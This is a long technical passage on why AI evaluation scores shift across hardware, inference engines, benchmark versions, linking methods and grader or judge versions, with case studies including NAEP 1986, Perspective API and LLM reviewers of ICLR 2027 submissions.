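The remaining variation comes mostly from how computers round the results of arithmetic. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds many numbers for each token, and the order of the additions can depend on the type of graphics processor (GPU), the software, and how many other requests the GPU is handling in the same batch. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

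In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured how often this changes the grade by running a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,380 questions from five benchmarks, with the same weights and greedy decoding throughout. Rane then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, GPU routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the other requests in the batch.

| What changed between runs | Texts that changed | Grades that flipped | Grades that flipped with batch-invariant kernels |
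|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except a restart | 24.6% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Order of the same requests | 29.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| One of seven features meant to leave answers unchanged | 28.5–31.0% | 1.5–1.8% | 0% |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 54.2% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

With the ordinary kernels, overall accuracy stayed within one point in every case, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In one comparison, 8-bit storage corrected 63 answers and made 61 correct ones wrong. A team that looks only at the average would miss these changes, which matter to anyone studying individual answers. The batch-invariant kernels gave repeatable results and made the model only about 4 per cent slower.

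Changing the inference engine, the software that runs the model, can have much larger effects. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five engines against a reference, with the same weights, prompts and GPU. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.5 per cent on a set of mathematics problems with the reference engine and 61.9 per cent with Ollama. Some differences came from default settings that users can correct, and others from numerical effects. Pape and colleagues also analysed 35,000 publications and found that researchers rarely report which engine they used.

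An engine can even ignore part of a file. Xu and Chen worked with a model whose settings file specifies one set of weights for two purposes, although the model file contains a separate second set. Earlier versions of vLLM, a popular engine, followed the settings and silently discarded the second set. The model file's hash would have matched even though the engine would have run a different model from the one in the file.

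Hardware can also change a model's outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that greedy decoding did not guarantee the same output across them. It recommends 32-bit arithmetic, which has smaller rounding errors than the usual 16-bit formats. When Xu and Chen moved one model to a second GPU, 58 per cent of its outputs changed, although their conclusions stayed the same.

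Much of this variation is avoidable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) attributes apparent randomness on identical hardware to additions being done in a different order. It found a truly unpredictable order only in certain routines for compressed weights. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) fixed the order across three generations of NVIDIA GPUs and obtained bit-identical results for the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic. A manifest should therefore also record the engine version, GPU type, numerical precision and batch settings.

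Where evaluators can't control these sources of variation, they need to measure the variation, and two runs are not enough. Rane compared three restarts of the same unchanged setup. One pair differed on 25 grades and another on 62. A test that used the pair with 25 differences as its baseline wrongly flagged the third run as a changed instrument. Rane recommends at least three baseline runs.

The variation can be larger for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, because an early difference can affect every later step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. At temperature zero, the standard deviation was still more than 1.5 points.

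### Why can't users hash a hosted model?

Many evaluators use a grader that runs on a provider's computers, so they don't have its weights and can't hash them. They can hash their own prompts and settings, and the grader's replies.

They can also check the model name returned with each reply. Zhang's program compares this name with the pinned version and stops if they differ. This catches a change of model that the provider discloses, but the provider could keep the same name and switch to another engine, GPU or numerical precision, any of which can change the output.

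Settings can be uncertain too. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined a safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI safety institute that did not set a temperature for its grader. The provider silently applied its default of 1.0, and some borderline answers switched between pass and fail in up to about half of the comparisons between runs. At temperature zero, one or two of the seven borderline answers still switched. Some newer Claude models no longer accept a temperature setting, so an evaluator who switches to one of them can't keep that line of the manifest.

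Evaluators using a hosted grader have to look for changes in its behaviour, for example by having it rescore the same stored answers at intervals. To hash the grader itself, they need one whose weights they can download and run on hardware they control.

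## When can scores from two versions of a benchmark be compared?

Benchmarks change after release, often because someone has found a fault in them. Scores from two versions remain comparable if the change can't affect any score, as when a programmer only renames a setting. Otherwise someone has to score at least some of the same models on both versions. How much work this takes depends on what changed:

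| What changed | Example | How to make old results comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A physics benchmark listed a wrong solution | Re-score the stored answers |
| Scoring code | A program rejected a correct formula in an unexpected form | Re-score the stored answers |
| Removed item | The data for one task became unavailable | Leave the item out of the old scores |
| Question or prompt | A question lacked a necessary assumption | Run the old models again |
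| Time limit | Models got more time for each task | Run the old models again |
| Broken environment | A software update stopped a task from working | Run the old models again on that task |

### Task versions in Inspect Evals

In Inspect Evals' version labels, such as 3-A, the number changes when new scores can't be compared with earlier ones, and the letter changes when the interface does. Renaming the setting max_toks to max_tokens breaks old commands but doesn't affect scores, so 3-D becomes 3-E. A change to the scoring logic turns 3-D into 4-D. One change can raise both parts, and neither part ever goes back, so 1-C can become 2-D but never 2-A.

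A higher version number is only a warning that scores may not be comparable. Correcting one answer and replacing the whole scoring method each raise the number by one, although their effects may be very different. Tasks in the same evaluation also get new version numbers together, so a task's number can go up when only a related task has changed. Users have to read the changelog to find out what changed.

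The software package that contains the tasks has a separate version number, which doesn't by itself show which tasks have changed. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* counts fixes to evaluations and scorers as patches, the smallest kind of release. Programmers often install patches without much thought, but these fixes can change scores. The changelog therefore gives the new task version beside the evaluation's name, as in "StrongREJECT (v2-B)".

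### A longer time limit in MLE-bench

Inspect Evals gives an example using MLE-bench, in which models enter machine-learning competitions. A user tests GPT-4o on version 3-A, upgrades the package, and then tests GPT-5 on version 4-B. According to the changelog, version 4-B, dated 26 February 2026, raised the time limit to six minutes per sample. More time may lead to better submissions, so the longer limit could explain some or all of GPT-5's lead.

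The user can find out by filling in the two missing scores. The guide supplies these numbers as an illustration, with standard errors:

| | Version 3-A | Version 4-B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% ± 6.1 | 92.0% ± 6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% ± 7 | 95.5% ± 4.4 |

In the original comparison, GPT-5 on 4-B led GPT-4o on 3-A by 4.6 points. On the same version the lead is 3.1 or 3.5 points, so the longer time limit would account for a little over a point. The standard error of each of these leads is at least 7 points if the runs are independent. Even after matching the versions to remove the unfair advantage, the scores are too noisy for the user to say which model is better.

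### Rerun the old models or keep the old version?

Running GPT-4o on version 4-B (backfilling) or GPT-5 on version 3-A (keeping the old version in use) would have made the comparison fair.

Backfilling takes more runs when there are many old results. Suppose a laboratory has scores for 12 older models and wants to add 3 new ones. Backfilling takes 12 extra runs, and the same number again after the next revision. If the laboratory tests the new models on the old version instead, it needs no extra runs, or 3 if it also wants their scores on the new version. At METR's usual pace, 12 runs one after another would take at least 12 to 24 weeks.

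Backfilling is also impossible for models that nobody outside the developer can run. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe an early example in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). When Meta's researchers compared their Llama models with PaLM and Chinchilla, they had to copy the older models' scores from technical reports because neither model was publicly available. They could not check whether the other teams had run the benchmarks the same way. Providers also retire or change models that were once available.

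The old version remains available for longer, but it keeps its errors and may already be too easy for new models. It can also stop working. Version 3-A of MLE-bench skips a competition on recognising whale calls because it was no longer available. Anyone using an earlier version that includes that competition can't run the whole test.

A sensible compromise is to keep the old version for the existing trend, start a new series on the corrected version, and run as many models as possible on both to see how the two series are related.

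### Differences between harnesses

A harness is the program that sends a benchmark's items to a model and scores the replies. Different harnesses can turn the same benchmark into different tests. Biderman and colleagues, who develop EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, cite a comparison of three harnesses running MMLU in which the models' scores and ranking differed widely.

They also tested two ways of presenting ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In the cloze style, the harness picks the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability after the question. In the MMLU style, the prompt lists the options with letters and the model chooses a letter. Moving from the cloze style to the MMLU style raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1 per cent to 72.4, while Llama-2-7B's went from 43.5 to 42.8, so Mistral's lead grew from about 7 points to about 30. GPT-NeoX-20B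 fell from 38.0 per cent to 26.6, close to chance. MMLU scores also differ by several points depending on whether the harness gives equal weight to every question or to each of the 57 subjects.

Updates to a single harness can have much smaller effects. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues, 2024) used two releases of the EleutherAI harness and a development version. Scores on ARC and MMLU differed by less than 1 per cent, mainly because of changes in batch size and task formatting. Differences this small matter little when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but they could change the order of a leaderboard on which neighbouring models are half a point apart.

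By 2024, naming the harness version had become common. Inspect Evals' task versions are more precise, because a harness release can contain hundreds of tasks, most of them unchanged.

Some leaderboards are less clear. The research firm Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used index that combines several benchmarks. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the index has had three named versions since 2024, and the firm has changed its scale at least five more times without renaming it. When the scale changed, the same models' scores typically fell to between 56 and 88 per cent of their former values. A model with 50 points might have dropped to between 28 and 44 without any change in its abilities.

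The study had to detect some changes from saved copies of the scores. It treated a benchmark as a new version if, between two consecutive copies, more than half of the models' scores changed and the median change was at least one percentage point. This check is useful for leaderboards without version labels, but it would miss a correction that affected only a few models.

### Six corrected physics benchmarks

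Correcting a benchmark can be worth these difficulties, because its errors can be much larger than the differences that evaluators want to measure. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions from six benchmarks. For each apparent failure, the physicists decided whether the model was wrong, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its official solution was faulty. On the three benchmarks from public sources, they attributed only 4 of 152 apparent failures to the model.

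The corrections raised scores sharply. Each figure here is the average accuracy over four attempts:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT-Benchmark, original | 50 | 61.0% | 53.5% | 50.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark, corrected | 49 | 87.2% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| PHYBench, original | 100 | 26.5% | 39.5% | 46.5% |
| PHYBench, corrected | 87 | 90.2% | 87.6% | 89.9% |

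CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives the clearest evidence because the same grader marked the answers before and after physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed one. No single adjustment to the old scores could have produced the new ones. Fable 5 gained nearly 32 points and GPT-5.6-Sol about 26, so GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5 shrank from 7.5 points to 2, while Fable 5's lead over Gemini grew from 3 points to 7.

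A repaired question may also be easier, because it includes information that the original left out. Ansari and colleagues added only assumptions that a solver needed to reach the intended answer, and they consider the physics task unchanged, but the repaired questions are still a new instrument.

On PHYBench, most of the problems came from the scoring program, which compares formulas by their structure. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls with a fourth on top, each of weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the answer key's √6P/18, but the program gave it zero points.

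After the correction, GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last place to first on PHYBench, but it leads Gemini by only one successful attempt out of 348. The correction is good evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol was not 20 points worse than Gemini, but it is no evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol is better.

The choice of questions to review may also have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol. On PHYBench and three of the other benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the original graders had rejected all of its attempts in an earlier run. Suppose two models each pass 60 of 100 questions. Reviewers look only at the first model's failures and remove 20 faulty questions, 10 of which the second model had passed. The first model now scores 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent, and the second scores 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent. Every removal was justified, but faulty questions that the first model passed are still in the test.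 Reviewers can avoid this by checking every question, or a random sample, without knowing which model failed it.

A change in score can be hard to trace to one cause, as with CritPt, a set of research-level problems. Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues, a group of physicists, did not have the official solutions, so they worked out their own for 56 of the problems. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 per cent on those 56 with the original wording, and 87.5 per cent after the physicists repaired the wording and excluded two problems. The repairs therefore explain little of the rise. The 14 missing problems also explain little of it, because GPT-5.6-Sol would still have scored 66 per cent on the full set if it had failed them all. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but without the official solutions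 and the original item scores, outsiders can't separate errors in the answer key from errors in the grading.

Correction is strongly justified here because the uncorrected scores were badly wrong about how well these models solve physics problems. The old scores should stay on record under their own version so that readers can see what changed and don't mistake the rise in scores for improvement in the models.

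### How do shared questions link two tests?

School examiners have the same difficulty, because they need new questions once the old ones become public. They often reuse some questions from the earlier test, called anchors, to convert scores from one test to the other. This conversion is called linking.

The usual method relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models of test answers. In a common version, the probability p that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

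p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary, and so is its unit. Two analyses can therefore give the same question different difficulties, just as two thermometers can show 20 °C and 68 °F in the same room.

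The anchors supply the conversion. Suppose three anchor questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −2, −1.5 and −1 on the new one. Then

old value = 2 × new value + 3

and a test-taker with an ability of −0.5 on the new scale has an ability of 2 on the old one. Real anchors never fit so neatly. One that lies far from the rest may have changed in difficulty, for example because it has entered a model's training data, and analysts may drop it.

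Linking assumes that the anchors, taken together, are as difficult in the new test as in the old one. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) points out that individual anchors may shift in difficulty as long as the set as a whole does not. The study also repeats the link for many plausible values of the question difficulties, so that the final comparison includes the uncertainty of the conversion. Analysts who treat the conversion as exact will be too confident about small changes.

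### The American reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) relied on this assumption for its 1986 reading test, which produced implausible results. Scores fell most steeply among 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*).

In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, which left changes to the assessment itself as a possible cause of the anomaly. They could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data because no comparable groups of students had taken the old and new forms at the same time.

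A government panel led by Edward Haertel found that the 1986 test was given 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and included more questions about students' backgrounds. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, reports that most of the panel thought these changes might have lowered weaker students' scores. They also suspected that the 1984 results were unusually high, possibly because more students leaving school had removed weaker 17-year-olds from the sample.

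Jeanne Chall, a reading researcher at Harvard, disagreed with the panel and argued that the declines were real. She suggested that one cause might be a move away from phonics, which teaches children to connect letters with sounds. Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain such a fall in two years. Both explanations fitted the scores, and more analysis of the same data could not have shown which was right.

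In 1988, NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and 1986 tests to samples of students (Education Week, 1988). Testers call this a bridge study. Because similar students take both tests in the same year, any difference in scores beyond chance must come from the tests.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported the results. According to Rothman, it found that the changed context had probably affected scores, and that reading had also declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages. Chall may therefore have been right that reading declined, but not that it declined as much as the scores suggested. The report described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP never published the 1986 scores as part of its trend.

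NAEP changed its methods afterwards. Its technical guide *Context Effects* explains that NAEP now keeps questions together in fixed blocks, and that questions for measuring change should appear in identical forms with identical timing. Where possible, NAEP links tests through equivalent random samples of students instead of shared questions. When it updated its long-term assessment in 2004, it again ran the old and new procedures side by side, and the results differed by only a few points.

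The problem has recurred elsewhere. Buros, a testing centre, concluded that moving the anchor questions within the test was the most likely cause of an unusual change in the reading results of Florida's third-graders in 2006.

Most AI benchmarks put each question to the model in a separate conversation, so neighbouring questions usually don't affect its answer. The rest of the context still does, including the instructions, worked examples, tools and time limit. A developer who copies 200 questions into a new benchmark with a new prompt can't assume that the questions are as difficult as before.

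### How many shared models does a link need?

AI evaluators can also link tests through shared test-takers. This is easier with models than with students because a model with fixed weights can take two long tests under the same conditions, without getting tired or learning from the first. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every question, which human examiners can rarely arrange, so all the models link different parts of a benchmark.

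A link between two versions can be very uncertain when it rests on only a few shared models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compares versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizons, using seven models with results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating new horizons to old ones has a slope of 1.21. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope would be 1. Taken at face value, the estimate means that horizons doubling every six months on the old version would double about every five months on the new one. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the true difference could be negligible or almost twice the estimate. With the same noise and spread of scores, an analyst would need about 31 shared models to reliably detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10 per cent.

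The answer can also depend on the scale used for the scores. The same study compares MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models. The slope is 1.31 in percentages, which suggests that MMLU-Pro spreads the models further apart. The slope is 0.98 on the logit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. This suggests a constant shift in scores between the two tests. Six models are too few to show which description is right.

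*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses average scores to put many benchmarks on one scale, because item-level results are often unavailable. The result therefore depends on how developers group questions into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count about twice as much.

A link is also least reliable for the models evaluators most want to compare. The shared models are usually older, and new models may score higher than any of them. If they do, the analyst has to assume that the relation between the two versions holds beyond the data. Developers who plan to replace a benchmark can reduce this risk by running models that span the full range of scores, including the strongest available, on both versions before they retire the old one.

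## What happens to scores when the grader changes?

A new grader can change the scores of old answers, and evaluators have little control over this when someone else maintains the grader. One example is a free Google service that researchers used for almost a decade.

### The Perspective API

Perspective API is a classifier for abusive comments, launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It gives each piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. News sites used it to moderate comments, and AI researchers used it to measure how often language models write toxic text. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time, did not announce every update, and gave users no way to call an earlier version.

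*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 pieces of web text, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The dataset's 2020 release included Perspective scores for both parts. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts with Perspective in February 2023. With a threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

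Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several prompts with unusual swear words rose from below 0.3 to above 0.5. These examples suggest that the newer version was often more accurate, but they are extreme cases, and Pozzobon and colleagues did not check the two sets of scores against human labels.

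Even an improved grader causes problems when old and new scores appear in the same table. HELM, a public leaderboard, had been adding models since November 2022 while keeping its existing toxicity scores. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored text of all 37 models. On HELM's main toxicity metric, the share of texts above the threshold, 13 models' scores changed. This led to 24 changes in rank, because a model's rank can also change when other models' scores do. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 0.107 to 0.090 and rose from 35th place to 23rd, with first place the least toxic. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 0.101 but dropped three places.

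A single result can also mix versions of the grader. Researchers usually report separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they score a model's new text with the current version but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts, the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the current version scores as non-toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than they do when one version scores both the prompts and the new text.

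### What does the closure leave behind?

Researchers could correct HELM's ranking because the texts still existed and the service still ran. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026, partly because demand for a separate toxicity tool is falling, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to help evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter the models' training data in 29. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to rerun the classifier to check these scores or add a new model to an old comparison.

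Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to preserve some of the record. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, so users also need the original datasets, parts of which may disappear. Developers can run a new classifier on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. They can't use the archive to find out how Perspective would have scored a new model's output, or to restore the 2020 version. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the guidelines for its human labellers, which would solve much of the problem.

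No replacement for Perspective is ready. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Switching to OpenAI's moderation classifier would make researchers dependent on another company. Researchers can download and pin safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, but these take their definition of harm from the prompt, so the prompt has to be versioned too.

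### Three ways a judge can change

Jigsaw kept its model private, so outsiders could see that the scores had moved but not what had changed inside. Zhang and Yang studied judges with downloadable weights and described each version with a formula:

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here s_v(x) is the score that version v gives to an object x, such as a research proposal. The list z(x) contains the judge's assessment of x on each criterion, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w_v determine how much each criterion counts, and the offset b_v makes the version more lenient or stricter overall. The function g_v converts the result into a score on the judge's scale, with better results getting higher scores.

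A new version can differ in any of these parts:

| Failure | What changes | Signature | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | The offset b | The mean moves, but the order stays the same | Calibrate old scores to the new scale |
| Changed order | The balance of the weights w | Some objects change places | Rescore the old objects or keep the old judge |
| Lost resolution | The function g becomes nearly flat | Most objects get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

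The formula simplifies what a language model does, and nobody can observe z(x) directly. The scores can therefore show which kind of failure occurred, but not which criterion gained or lost weight.

### Why can't a corrected mean restore the order?

Take three proposals and, to keep the arithmetic simple, two criteria. The old judge gives soundness three quarters of the weight and novelty one quarter. The new judge reverses these weights and adds one point to every score. The numbers are invented:

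| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score | New score minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean | | | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Subtracting one point makes the means equal, but B is still ahead of A. A funder with money for one proposal would have chosen A under the old judge and would now choose B. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't help either, because any conversion that maps higher scores to higher scores keeps B ahead of A.

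No formula can recover the new score from the old one, because the old score does not record how a proposal earned its points. A lookup table that turned 7 into 6, 6 into 7 and 2 into 5 would work for these three proposals, but it would give a 6 to a fourth proposal with 7 on both criteria, whose old score is also 7 but whose new score is 8. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that if the balance of the weights changes and the objects are varied enough, some pairs keep their order and others reverse it.

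### Results for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of judges on 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions that human reviewers had already rated. They used 48 of the proposals as anchors, of which 12 were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were not chosen for being either. The other 300 formed the pool. They identified each judge by the hash of its revision and kept the prompt and settings the same within each pair.

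In the table, changes in the mean are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Agreement in order is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mean, anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Change in mean, pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
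| Agreement between old and new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Agreement of old version with itself | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Agreement of new version with itself | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Top 30% of proposals replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Tied pairs | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Changing the Qwen version mainly moved the origin of the scale, as the new version was more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals alike. The change replaced 37 per cent of the top group, but much of that was chance, since running the same version twice replaced 24 per cent with the old version and 29 per cent with the new one.

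Gemma's small change in the pool mean could be chance, but it combines large movements in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter with the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient with the highest third. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as the main sign that the ranking changed, but it is weak evidence on its own, because a judge that only stretched its scale would produce the same pattern without changing the ranking. Two other results are more convincing: the two versions agreed with each other much less than either agreed with itself, and the best straight-line conversion from old to new scores removed less than 8 per cent of the variation in how much individual proposals moved. Gemma's movements were also repeatable. When Zhang and Yang measured them twice, the two sets correlated at 0.81, compared with only 0.25 for Qwen.

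The new version of Mistral gave 93 per cent of the pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones, so it could still tell them apart. Changing the temperature did not help, but rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, reducing the share of anchors with the most common score from about 90 per cent to between 50 and 73 per cent. A team that looked only at the average score would have seen a more lenient judge and might have tried to correct it by subtracting a constant, which would not have restored the spread.

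Zhang and Yang also checked whether the newer judges knew more about the research. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same sheet of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD, which could be chance, and sheets of irrelevant facts worked about as well. But the sheets rarely mentioned a proposal's flaws, so notes from an expert might have more effect.

### An audit before the switch

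Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on a set of anchors before it scores anything important. The audit takes about 200 calls and asks three questions in order:

1. Has the judge lost resolution? If more than half the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates sound anchors from flawed ones (by less than 0.30 SD), do not use it.
2. Has the order changed? If the two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself, rescore the old objects or keep the old judge.
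3. Has the origin moved? If the versions disagree about more than 10 per cent of accept-or-reject decisions, calibrate.

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing much of the data, so the three original pairs are not a fair test of them. Two later pairs were a better test. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than V4 Flash. Both new judges still separated sound from flawed proposals, but both pairs disagreed on more than 10 per cent of decisions, so the audit recommended calibration. On 220 pool proposals, the GPT pair disagreed on 33 per cent of decisions, and calibration reduced this to 19 per cent. They did not repeat this larger test with the DeepSeek pair.

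These two tests did not use the question about order. By that rule, the GPT pair would have needed rescoring, because its agreement on the anchors was 0.85 between versions, lower than the 0.89 and 0.92 within them. All three original pairs would also fail, including Qwen, where the difference is small. The rule needs a minimum difference, or it will trigger rescoring after almost every update.

The anchors also gave inaccurate estimates of the size of a change, too large for Gemma and too small for GPT, whose shift in the pool was 0.73 SD. Calibration can also fail. The old Gemma judge had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to show how its scale related to the new one, and a correction based on 24 of them increased the difference in means. About 24 anchors were enough to classify a working judge correctly, provided they included both sound and flawed examples.

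### The same papers under newer reviewers

Guo (2026) found much larger changes in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*. Between 8 and 15 November 2026, twenty models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. The conference had not yet decided which papers to accept, so no model could have remembered the outcome. Each model read the same text and rated it from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance) on the official form. Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as an acceptance.

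For the main test, Guo drew papers at random and registered in advance that a fall of at least 25 percentage points would count as drift:

| Change of version | Papers | Accepted by earlier version | Accepted by later version | Moved down | Moved up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% | 95 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% | 32 | 0 |

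Chance can't explain the falls of 52 and 53 points. On an earlier sample of up to 24 papers, rerunning the same version moved one to five papers across the line, some of them upwards, while changing the version moved 15 of 22 papers for Opus and 17 of 24 for Gemini, all downwards.

The prompt does not explain the falls either. Guo told both Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30 per cent of submissions and asked them to rate accordingly, but Opus 4.6 accepted 92 per cent of the earlier sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 per cent.

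The rating scale makes the effect look larger. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so judging many middling papers a little more harshly could turn most of them from acceptances into rejections. Guo also asked the models where each paper ranked among all submissions. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.94 and 0.87 for repeated runs of the same version. This suggests that the scale's origin moved a long way and the order of the papers changed somewhat. When each version accepted the 30 per cent of papers it ranked highest, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their ratings.

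To find out where the change came from, Guo removed the ratings and recommendations from the reviews and had each version rate both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. These are the shares accepted, for the same 57 papers:

| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques by Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Critiques by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Opus 5.5 rated the same critiques more generously than Opus 4.6 did, but the critiques it wrote were much more damaging. After another model had rewritten them in neutral language, its critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A third model checked the lists for 30 papers and found support in the text for 83 per cent of the weaknesses listed by Opus 5.5 and 87 per cent of those listed by Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to have found more faults without inventing many more. When the raters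 could also see the paper, however, Opus 5.5 was the less generous rater, accepting 14 points fewer than Opus 4.6 from the same critiques.

On the earlier sample, 31 per cent of human reviews favoured acceptance, compared with 82 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 12 per cent for Opus 5.5. Yet the two versions' rankings agreed with the human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.43. A conference could rank papers about equally well with either version, but it would need a different cutoff for each. ICLR announces its decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo has registered tests of how well the models predict them.

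### Are newer graders stricter or more accurate?

Evidence on whether newer graders are stricter is mixed. Guo's two main comparisons might suggest that they are. Of eleven steps between consecutive model generations in the same study, six lowered the share of accepted papers by 25 to 71 points. The other five changed it by 12 points or less, and two of those were increases. In Zhang and Yang's experiments, the newer Qwen and Mistral judges were more lenient and GPT-5.5 was stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of essay grading, found that all five version changes shifted the scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

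A newer grader may also be more accurate, even if it reorders all the results. Gemma 4's scores correlated with human ratings of soundness at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open-weight judges. A lab should probably adopt the new judge in such a case and rescore its old results, because keeping the old judge would preserve a worse ranking.

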